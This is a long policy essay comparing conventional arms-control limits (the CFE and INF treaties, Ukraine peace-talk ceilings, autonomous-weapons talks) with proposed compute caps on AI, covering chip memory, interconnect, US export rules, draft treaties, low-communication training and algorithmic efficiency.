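The most likely explanation is that the dispute was about who could hold equipment and where, and the old categories were good enough for that. The Warsaw Pact no longer existed, and three of its former members had joined NATO that March. Russia was worried about Western forces moving closer to its borders, and NATO was worried about Russian forces in Georgia, Moldova and the flank regions. The adapted treaty therefore gave each state a national ceiling on its own equipment and a territorial ceiling on all the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on its soil, including those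 of foreign forces. It also allowed more inspections and strengthened a state's right to refuse foreign troops.

Keeping the categories allowed the parties to reuse definitions, lists of types and inspection rules that had taken years to agree. A new category for cruise missiles would have required a count in thirty states. It would also have revived the argument about navies, since many of those missiles were on ships. NATO had a large lead in guided weapons, so it had no obvious reason to offer to limit them.

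States outside the CFE system could not join it because the adapted treaty never took effect. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia entered NATO in 2004 with no ceilings, even on tanks.

### Restricting production

Krause next proposed limiting how many treaty-limited weapons a state could build each year. American officials had worried that Soviet factories were turning out far more tanks than an army under CFE ceilings would need. A large tank or missile factory is easier to monitor than hundreds of depots, because it stays in one place and finished weapons have to leave through a gate. Monitoring factories works less well for small drones, which many workshops can assemble from commercial parts.

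The strongest objection to production limits was that the United States wanted to keep its technical lead outside Europe. Krause concluded that such limits would probably require a more global agreement that also covered arms exports.

Governments may also resist limits because arms factories provide jobs. Czechoslovakia had put 1,500 tanks and about 2,000 artillery pieces up for sale, and the United States protested Czechoslovak plans to sell tanks to Iran and Syria. The Czechoslovak government replied that it could not give up the deal without substantial aid to convert its arms industry to civilian work.

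### Restricting research and testing

Krause considered limits on research itself "virtually impossible to implement", whether they restricted what engineers may study, how much a state may spend, or the military use of civilian technology. Military research is secret, and a laboratory working on a missile seeker may look much like one working on a camera.

Testing is easier to control because a new missile eventually has to fly, and other states can track the flight by radar or satellite. Krause therefore proposed banning tests of certain prototypes and components, modeled on a nuclear test ban. This would allow basic research but discourage procurement, since few armies would buy an untested missile.

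Such a ban would miss much of a reconnaissance-strike complex. DARPA's engineers tested the seekers for Assault Breaker on towers and helicopters, and a foreign government would have had trouble distinguishing those tests from ordinary flying. The software that matches radar reports to targets can be tested indoors.

### A treaty that limited the missile itself

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that an agreement can limit a munition directly. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, together with their launchers. Despite its name, the treaty covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones. By mid-1991 the two states had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

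It combined three of Krause's steps by banning possession, production and flight testing. UNIDIR's *Conventional forces and arms limitation in Europe* (1989), a study by French researchers for a United Nations institute, credits it with speeding up the discussions on conventional weapons. The CFE negotiators therefore had a recent example of a limit that went beyond platforms.

Several things made it possible to check compliance with the INF Treaty. Each side declared the number, location and dimensions of its missiles, and inspectors visited the sites, watched the destruction and could return at short notice. The Soviet SS-20 was more than 16 metres long and travelled on a very large truck, so it was harder to hide than a guided shell. For up to thirteen years, each side could also keep inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a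 permitted intercontinental missile with a stage that resembled part of the SS-20, so the inspectors had to make sure that nothing else left in its place.

The treaty also set precise rules for measuring range. A new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance its owner had flown it in tests, which the other side could observe. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, which was harder to establish because a state can test one over less than its full range.

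The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended after a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States accused Russia of testing it first beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed the longer tests from a fixed launcher only for missiles not meant for use on land. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so neither side could send a team to settle the matter, and the United States withdrew in August 2019.

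The ban lasted three decades, and the Böll paper gives some evidence that it mattered for conventional forces. It reports that proposals to leave the treaty surfaced in Russia in 2000, 2005–2007 and 2012–2013, apparently because the military wanted a conventionally armed equivalent of the SS-20. But the treaty bound only two states' forces and did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, such as the cruise missiles that the American-led coalition fired at Iraq in 2003.

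An INF-style limit is a good model for large ground-launched missiles but a poor one for bomb kits, portable missiles and data links, which have no visible feature as useful as range.

### From the German initiative to the Ukraine talks

In August 2016 Frank-Walter Steinmeier, then Germany's foreign minister and chairman of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), called for a new start in conventional arms control. He wanted regional ceilings, minimum distances between forces, and talks that took account of new weapons such as drones and of small, mobile units and the transport they depend on. His proposal would have covered how quickly an army could move as well as what it owned, but it included no method for measuring either.

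That December, the OSCE's members agreed to begin what became the Structured Dialogue, a series of meetings on threats and military forces. Officials compared force postures and exercises but did not negotiate ceilings. The objection in *Under the gun* applies here too, because Russia's neighbours doubted that talks would change its behaviour.

Negotiators came closer to limiting a missile's capability in spring 2022, when Russia and Ukraine discussed a peace treaty in Istanbul. Russia wanted to limit Ukraine's peacetime army, and the drafts, which later became public, contain each side's figures. DeCamp (2026), in *Ukraine Wants Western Funding for 800,000-Strong Military for 10 Years After War*, also gives the troop figures.

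| Limit on Ukraine | Russia's figure | Ukraine's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 85,000 | 250,000 |
| Tanks | 342 | 800 |
| Maximum missile range | 40 km | 280 km |

Russia and Ukraine were furthest apart on range, where Ukraine's limit was seven times Russia's, compared with about three times for troops and just over two for tanks. Russia's limit would have ruled out Ukraine's Tochka-U missiles, which could fly about 120 kilometres, and the guided rockets that reached Russian ammunition depots later that year. Ukraine's limit would have allowed both.

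The drafts therefore counted people, platforms and one measure of performance. They would have left Russia's own missiles unlimited. A limit on missile range would also have needed a rule for one-way attack drones, some of which now fly more than 1,000 kilometres.

Later proposals returned to limiting troop numbers. An American plan of November 2025 would have capped Ukraine's armed forces at 600,000, and European governments responded by proposing a peacetime cap of 800,000. The American plan set no limit on missile range, but Ukraine would have lost its security guarantee if it fired a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg "without cause". This condition would have restricted the use of missiles rather than their possession.

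By November 2026, according to DeCamp, Ukraine was asking Western governments to pay for an army of 800,000 for ten years after the war. That number, first offered as a ceiling, had become a target. DeCamp reports that Russia had continued to seek limits on Ukraine's army but that it was unclear whether these were still a priority.

The outlines of the latest American proposals mention no ceiling on weapons. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. and Europe draft new four-point Ukraine peace plan including security guarantees* (2026) lists reconstruction, security guarantees, a ceasefire and energy. Meduza's *US peace plan would offer Ukraine EU membership in exchange for dropping* (2026) adds a demilitarised zone in the part of the Donetsk region that Russia has not captured. Such a zone would restrict where soldiers and weapons may be, regardless of their quality. The details were still unknown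 in late October, so the plan may contain unreported limits.

Washington has also offered to discuss Europe's security after the war, and the Kremlin has embraced the offer, according to ABC News' *Russia dusts off its prewar demands as the US raises discussing European* (2026). One revived demand, that NATO pull back to its 1997 positions, again concerns location, as i24NEWS's *Russia demands NATO pullback to 1997 positions in Ukraine talks* (2026) reports. Moscow's draft treaties of December 2021 combined this demand with a ban on deploying ground-launched intermediate- and shorter-range missiles where they could reach the other side's territory. The ban would have restored part of the INF Treaty as a limit on which territory missiles could reach. NATO rejected the pullback because it would have left its eastern members without allied troops.

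### Rules for autonomous weapons

A separate United Nations process deals with target selection, a function that the CFE negotiators never tried to limit. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially harmful arms, agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action.

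According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), most states wanted a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. Some governments objected even to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate". Decisions require consensus, so any state that builds these weapons has a veto. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called the mandate "watered-down".

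The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation. Such an agreement would sort weapons by how much control a person has over each attack, so an army could own any number of drones that met the rule.

Verification would be at least as hard as for the modernisation limits Krause described. Two drones with the same camera and explosive charge may differ only in whether they wait for an operator's approval before attacking. That difference can be a single software setting, which the owner can change after the inspector has left.

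## What does a cap on AI chips miss if it ignores interconnect and memory?

Some proposals for controlling artificial intelligence would limit how many AI chips (processors designed to train and run AI models) a state or company may hold, or how many arithmetic operations it may use to train a model. Both limits are compute caps, and they have much in common with the CFE Treaty's ceilings on tanks and guns. A cap that counts only chips or operations leaves out memory and the links between chips, which partly determine what the chips can do.

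Two systems on the market show how much it can matter what a cap counts. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the specifications of the DGX H100 SuperPOD, from the American company Nvidia, and the CloudMatrix 384, from China's Huawei. Each is a large set of AI chips that the manufacturer has wired together.

| | DGX H100 SuperPOD | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
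| AI chips | 256 | 384 |
| Operations per second | 253 quadrillion | 230 quadrillion |
| Memory | 20,480 GB | 49,152 GB |

Huawei's system has 50 per cent more chips than Nvidia's and 2.4 times as much memory, but about 9 per cent less arithmetic throughput.

### Arithmetic, memory and links

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. An AI chip keeps the parameters in memory mounted next to the processor. Memory capacity is how much data this memory can hold, and memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read it. Interconnect means the links that carry data between chips, from short cables inside a cabinet to optical fibre between cities.

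Training repeats a short cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, work out how each parameter should change, and apply the changes. A batch contains thousands or millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so a chip can use each parameter in many calculations every time it reads that parameter from memory. The speed of arithmetic is therefore usually the main limit on a single chip.

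Memory capacity determines how many chips must share a model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store planned changes and some running averages as well as the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 GB, the full memory of 14 Nvidia H100 chips. Chips that share a model constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and groups of chips that train copies of it on different text combine their changes after every step. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) gives this exchange as the reason companies normally train large models in a single data centre. If the links are too slow, the chips wait for data, as the launchers in a reconnaissance-strike complex wait for a slow headquarters.

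Running a model has two stages. The chip first reads the user's request, and it can process all the tokens together, so arithmetic is again the main limit. It then writes the answer one token at a time and has to read the parameters from memory again for each new token, so memory bandwidth usually limits this stage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite tests of Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. On 16 chips it read about 5,000 tokens a second but wrote only about 1,000. Memory capacity also matters, because at two bytes per parameter this model takes up 810 GB and does not fit on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB between them.

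### Writing text on two chips

A chip serving one user can generate tokens no faster than its memory bandwidth divided by the number of bytes it reads for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each requires reading 70 GB per token. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, which limits it to about 48 tokens a second. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, reads 4.0 terabytes a second and can reach about 57. Yet the H20 performs only 148 trillion operations a second, against 989 trillion for the H100. A cap on arithmetic would therefore count nearly seven H20s as one H100, although each H20 can generate text faster for a single user.

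The H20 loses this advantage when many people use it at once. The chip can read a parameter once and use it for every user's next token, so its total output rises with the number of users until arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations.

| Users at once | H100, total tokens a second | H20, total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
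| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 10 | 479 | 571 |
| 50 | 2,393 | 1,057 |
| 150 | 7,064 | 1,057 |

The H20 stays ahead of the H100 up to about 22 users. Counting only arithmetic understates the H20's value about eightfold for one user but is about right for 150. These figures are upper bounds and ignore the memory that each user's conversation takes up. Once the model is loaded, the H20 has 26 GB left for conversations and the H100 has 10 GB, so a single H100 might not have room for 150 long ones.

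### Sending 200 gigabytes

Suppose two groups of chips train copies of a model with 100 billion parameters and must exchange a two-byte change for each parameter. That is 200 GB of data. Engineers usually give link speeds in bits per second, and a byte has eight bits, so the groups must exchange 1,600 gigabits.

| Speed of the link | Time to send 200 GB |
|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s, a typical speed inside a data centre | 4 seconds |
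| 25 Gb/s | 64 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 27 minutes |
| 1 Mb/s | 18.5 days |

Each Llama 3.1 training step took about six seconds. On the fastest of these links, the exchange could happen while the chips worked on the next batch. On the slowest, a run of 100,000 steps with an exchange after each would take about 5,000 years. The number of chips and their arithmetic speed are the same in both cases.

### What US export rules have measured

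American export controls are the best-documented test of a unit of account for AI chips. They restrict sales but do not cap how many chips an American company may own, or how many chips below the thresholds a Chinese company may hold. They still show how manufacturers respond when a government chooses which features of a chip to measure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, set the first thresholds in October 2022. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip's links to other chips could carry at least 600 GB a second, not counting links to its own working memory, and the chip scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic performance. The score is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100, for example, scores 989 × 16, or 15,824.

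Nvidia's A100 chip met both criteria for restriction. Within weeks, Nvidia introduced the A800, which had the same arithmetic and memory but slower links of 400 GB a second. It likewise made the H800 by cutting the H100's links from 900 GB a second to 400. Minor alterations had similarly removed Soviet-built MT-LB carriers from the CFE count.

Good engineers could partly overcome the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and wrote software that let the chips exchange data while they were calculating. The reduced links were also still very fast, carrying 400 GB/s (3,200 Gb/s), eight times as much as the 400 Gb/s link in the table above.

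In October 2023 the bureau stopped testing link speed and covered any chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also set lower thresholds, including one at 2,400, for chips with high arithmetic performance for their area. In 2022 Nvidia had slowed its chips' links and kept their arithmetic performance. This time it cut arithmetic performance instead, designing the H20 with a score of 2,368. The H20 kept the H100's full link speed of 900 GB a second and had more memory and higher memory bandwidth than the H100.

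In December 2024 the government then restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, but exempted stacks built into a finished AI chip. This made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own equivalent of the H20 but did not stop them from buying the H20 itself. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell them the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. That summer it agreed to grant such licences.

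In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of two much stronger chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The rule that followed, in the Federal Register (2026), replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with an arithmetic score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The MI325X is just under both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB a second.

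*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the American research institute IAPS, explains why the second figure, memory bandwidth, matters. Higher bandwidth lets developers train larger models, use their chips more efficiently and adopt memory-intensive designs. The BIS policy also limits H200 exports to China to less than half of the chip's total US sales, the nearest thing in these rules to a ceiling on quantity.

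Memory bandwidth thus took more than three years to become a published threshold for finished chips, and by then the government was relaxing its policy. A single score for "computing power" would have hidden the fact that the H200 performs 6.7 times as much arithmetic as the H20 but reads its memory only 20 per cent faster. The change is very large for a company that wants to train models but small for one that runs a model for a few users at a time.

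### What treaty proposals count

The most detailed treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, does count memory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². It would also require owners to keep any cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

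A cluster exceeds this limit if it has more arithmetic capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB. If the limit covered only arithmetic, an owner could keep 106 H20s without declaring them, and these would have about eight times the memory and memory bandwidth of 16 H100s. The memory test reduces the number to 13. The draft does not mention memory bandwidth, but in this case the memory limit also restricts it, since 13 H20s can read about as much data per second as 16 H100s.

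Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, explains that the memory limit is meant to limit model size, because when separate groups of chips train a model together over slow links, each group normally has to hold a full copy of it. A developer who wants the same performance from a smaller model has to train it for longer, which takes more computing.

The draft also counts chips as part of the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on a task together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary users would not exceed it by accident. Under the last condition, two distant groups of chips training one model are a single cluster however slow the link between them. But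 it is much harder for an inspector to establish what an owner uses a link for than to measure its speed.

The draft's notes say that memory matters less than operations per second, and its limits on training runs count only operations. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the threshold for a ban. They also propose restricting research, because better algorithms would make both thresholds less meaningful.

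*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other proposals for agreements on AI or for ways to verify them. Only three of the others set numerical thresholds: a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Bans clusters faster than | Also restricts links? |
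|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | no figure | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | no figure, but monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ operations | 10¹⁹ operations a second | No |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁰ operations a second | Yes |

Of these four, only the plan by Miotti and colleagues relies on operations and their speed without restricting links. Its speed ceiling equals about 10,000 H100s, or nearly seven times as many H20s. Two existing laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, also count operations alone, but exceeding their thresholds gives developers extra duties rather than triggering a ban.

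The proposals about verification are less specific. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, with no figure for memory or links. It treats the links as a source of evidence. Devices on the cables would record the data passing between chips, and inspectors would check whether the data matched the work the owner had declared.

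Memory would be easier to count than most of the equipment the CFE Treaty left out. The manufacturer builds it into the same package as the processor, so an inspector who knows a chip's model usually knows its memory. By contrast, guided shells can be stored far from any gun, and replacing a cable can change the link between chips.

### Small groups of chips with slow links

Because people can change the links between chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors divide the chips in a declared data centre into groups of, for example, 128. Links inside each group would run at 400 Gb/s or more, but links out of it at only 1 Mb/s. A group could still run a model for users, but it would be nearly useless for training a large model with other groups. Inspectors would check the equipment on visits and with cameras, and would not need to see the owner's models, data or software.

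The idea works because text is tiny compared with the changes to a model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart estimated the difference for Llama 3.1. A group training it in the ordinary way would have to send about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB a second. A group running it for users would receive about 40,000 tokens a second. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token needs only 17 bits, so the total is 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication.

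Scher and Thiergart then allowed for methods that reduce communication. In one experiment, a small model of 150 million parameters had trained about as well when its copies exchanged changes only every 500 steps. With 1.1 billion parameters, exchanging every 125 steps gave slightly worse results than ordinary training, and every 500 steps was worse still. Other researchers had compressed the changes 117-fold without harm, although they were adjusting an already trained model. Scher and Thiergart assumed a hundredfold saving from each method, or 10,000-fold together. Training would then require sending 8.1 GB about every ten minutes. A 1 Mb/s link would take 18 hours to carry that, so training would still be about 100 times slower.

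They also considered a developer who spreads the layers of one model across many groups, so the groups exchange intermediate results instead of changes to parameters. In their example, such a system could process only 12.5 tokens a second. Even with hundredfold compression, it would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama 3.1.

The slow links would inconvenience legitimate users. Loading Llama 3.1 into a group would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose a switch that briefly allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. A developer could misuse it to exchange changes between groups, but at 6.2 seconds a step, the exchanges would be about 28,000 steps apart, far more than the experiments had tried. Models that produce images or video might not work within the limit. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could restore the fast links quickly, so other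 states would have little time to react.

A change in how developers train models could weaken the scheme more. If most of the computing went into generating text for the model to learn from, the groups could do that part separately, with little communication. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, already works partly this way.

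### Training with little communication

Engineers have further reduced the communication that training needs since Scher and Thiergart made their estimate. Much of this work builds on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the total change since the last exchange. A central program averages the changes and returns the result to every site. A 2025 version sends different parts of the model at different times and uses four bits for each value instead of the usual 16.

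In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) went further by letting the sites work without waiting for one another. They divided the model into 24 parts and exchanged one part at each step. With eight groups of chips, they trained models of up to 9 billion parameters that performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for its conventionally trained counterpart, and matched it on image tests. For a model of this size trained across two data centres, with one-second steps and the chips busy 90 per cent of the time, the method reduced the required link speed from 183 Gbit/s to 0.75 Gbit/s.

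This is a serious problem for a threshold of 25 Gbit/s. Ordinary training of that model would exceed the threshold seven times over, while the new method would use 3 per cent of it. Parshall similarly thinks the threshold would do little to hinder anyone determined to evade the agreement, except with the very smallest clusters. The much stricter limit of 1 Mb/s would still rule out the new method, which needs 750 times that bandwidth even for a model far smaller than the largest ones.

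Reddy recently simulated training at four sites joined by long-distance fibre, which gives some idea of how much further the savings might go. A very small model trained to completion needed about five bits per value, while a language model with 70 million parameters tolerated one bit early in its training. Compared with 16 bits, that is a compression of between 3 and 16 times, well below the hundredfold that Scher and Thiergart had allowed for. But Reddy's language model was far from fully trained, and he did not establish what a large model needs late in training.

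The savings also come with some loss of quality, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), because DiLoCo combines separately trained copies of a model. But the paper also reports that DiLoCo's results improve predictably as models grow and can equal those of ordinary training. The published comparisons by Douillard and colleagues stop at 9 billion parameters, so they are strong evidence that the method works but weaker evidence about models with hundreds of billions.

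Rahman concludes that slow links alone would not prevent large-scale training, and that an agreement should therefore limit memory as well as computing in unregistered clusters. A 1 Mb/s limit on link speed can help only where inspectors control the cables, and the owner of undeclared chips would ignore it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hidden clusters become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times the draft agreement's threshold for declaration.

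## Can a cap on computing hold when algorithms improve?

Even a compute cap that covered memory and links as well as arithmetic would not limit how well developers use their chips. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, rises as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. A cap of 10²⁶ operations therefore allows a more capable model each year, much as a ceiling of 20,000 tanks allowed a stronger army once the tanks had thermal sights.

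### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure the gain from better algorithms by how much less computing is needed to reach the same capability. If one developer needs 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another matches it a year later with 10²⁵, efficiency has risen sixfold. But it is hard to tell whether two models match, because developers often test them on different benchmarks (standard sets of problems), and good models soon solve nearly everything in an old benchmark.

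Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fitted 1,324 test results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The expected score rises towards 100 per cent the further capability exceeds difficulty, and falls towards zero the further it lies below. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if each shares tests with other models. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, had an estimated capability of 1.60, and its successor GPT-5 had one of 2.65.

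Ho and colleagues next separated the effect of better methods from that of extra computing, using three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same training recipe but different amounts of computing. On average, ten times as much computing raised capability by about 0.39 points. But the best models of each period improved by about 0.3 points a year more than their extra computing could explain. Without better methods, a developer would need about six times as much computing to gain 0.3 points, so the central estimate is that efficiency rises sixfold a year.

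That figure is very uncertain. The estimated yearly gain is fivefold for the first Llama family, fourfold for the second and about twentyfold for Llama 3.1. With the margins of error, it could be anywhere from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. They also had too little data to test whether efficiency rises as fast for small training runs as for large ones.

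### What happens to a fixed cap

Suppose governments cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations and efficiency then rises sixfold a year. After one year, a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ operations with the original methods. After two years, the equivalent is 3.6 × 10²⁷. To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two.

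Other estimates from the Llama families lead to very different caps.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a run of 10²⁶ is worth after two years | Cap that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 times | 4 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10²³ |

The right cap after two years differs 25-fold between the top and bottom rows. If governments assumed a fourfold annual gain and the true gain was twentyfold, they would by then be permitting runs 25 times too large.

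### Models below the legal thresholds

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published the most direct evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is already too high to catch many leading models. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run.

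Existing laws and the main proposals set their thresholds at or below this level.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold in operations | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety duties |
| European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk, with extra duties |
| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | 10²⁵, for large companies only | Testing, publication and outside evaluation |
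| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban |

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 therefore fall below the two American states' thresholds. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that relying on 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had escaped regulation for this reason. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving, but a low threshold determines only which companies the rules cover. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) criticises a leaked bill that the company drafted for letting outside evaluators certify themselves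 and for overriding state laws on frontier AI.

If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, cutting a computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ offsets only about 15 months of progress. Anthropic (2026) accepts that the computing needed for a dangerous model may fall, and The Decoder reports that the company wants to review the criteria at least once a year.

Kaplan's statement is strong evidence about Claude, but it does not mean that every dangerous model will soon take little computing to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing. One such proposal, Plan A, would let everyone publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Forum user Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest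 Claude models to have used more. He guessed that one of them, Fable 5, might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If newer methods were three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. His figures are guesses, but he is right to distinguish between models, because those at the frontier differ in strength and a threshold may catch only the strongest.

### What still depends on computing

A cap on computing can slow progress without stopping it. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models was rising by about 0.55 points a year. They estimate that if the amount of computing had stayed constant, better methods alone would still have added about 0.3 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, two OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Freezing the size of the largest training runs might therefore have cut the pace by slightly less than half. The plausible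 range for better methods alone is 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the cut could have been very large or hardly noticeable.

This split gives algorithms a smaller role than Kaplan does. One possible reason is that Ho and colleagues' data end in late 2025, and algorithmic progress may have sped up since. McCandlish expects it to accelerate further as AI systems do more of the research. A freeze in 2027 might therefore slow progress less than the older figures imply.

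Finding better methods takes computing. Kaplan calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training text and for reinforcement learning. A cap on the size of a single run does not restrict most of these uses. The computing for one run of 10²⁶ operations is enough for 10,000 experiments of 10²² each, and the draft agreement requires no approval for experiments below that size. A limit on the number of chips would force a developer to choose between experiments and large runs.

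Deciding what counts as part of a training run is a related problem. Some developers train a small model partly on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. Ho and colleagues left such models out of their estimate because the figure for the final run does not include the computing used to train the larger model. A legal threshold that counted only the final run would also miss that computing. A company could train one very large model before a cap took effect and then use it to train many small ones.

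Some methods also bring large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. The design might make a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If it was discovered when runs were small and became valuable as they grew, part of the apparent algorithmic gain came from the growth in computing, and a cap on computing would remove that part.

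Davidson thinks scale probably has only a small effect on yearly estimates of efficiency gains. In his example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The methods of 2025 would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so efficiency seems to have risen by a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company can train a model with the new methods but only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. The gain is still large because the company's computing grew only threefold between the two measurements.

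He asked whether AI research could speed itself up with a fixed stock of chips, so his conclusion applies best to a cap that holds runs at their present size. The draft agreement's ban begins at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of 10²⁶. Developers would have to return to a smaller scale, where some of their current methods may work less well, so they would probably lose more than under a freeze.

### Lowering the cap every year

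Under a falling cap, inspectors would check the number of operations, as they would under a fixed cap, but compare it with a lower limit each year. They could use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips in a data centre have done, then check that the owner's declared training runs add up to about the same total. Baker and colleagues describe this method but list several parts of it as unsolved, including how to estimate the power that a given piece of work should use.

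Governments would also have to agree on how fast to lower the cap. They could watch a capability index for signs that progress was speeding up. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, such an index detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of cases where the pace had not changed. A government that wanted to keep training could cite that false-alarm rate to contest every reduction. A schedule fixed in advance would avoid a new negotiation each year, but it could turn out to be far too strict or too lax.

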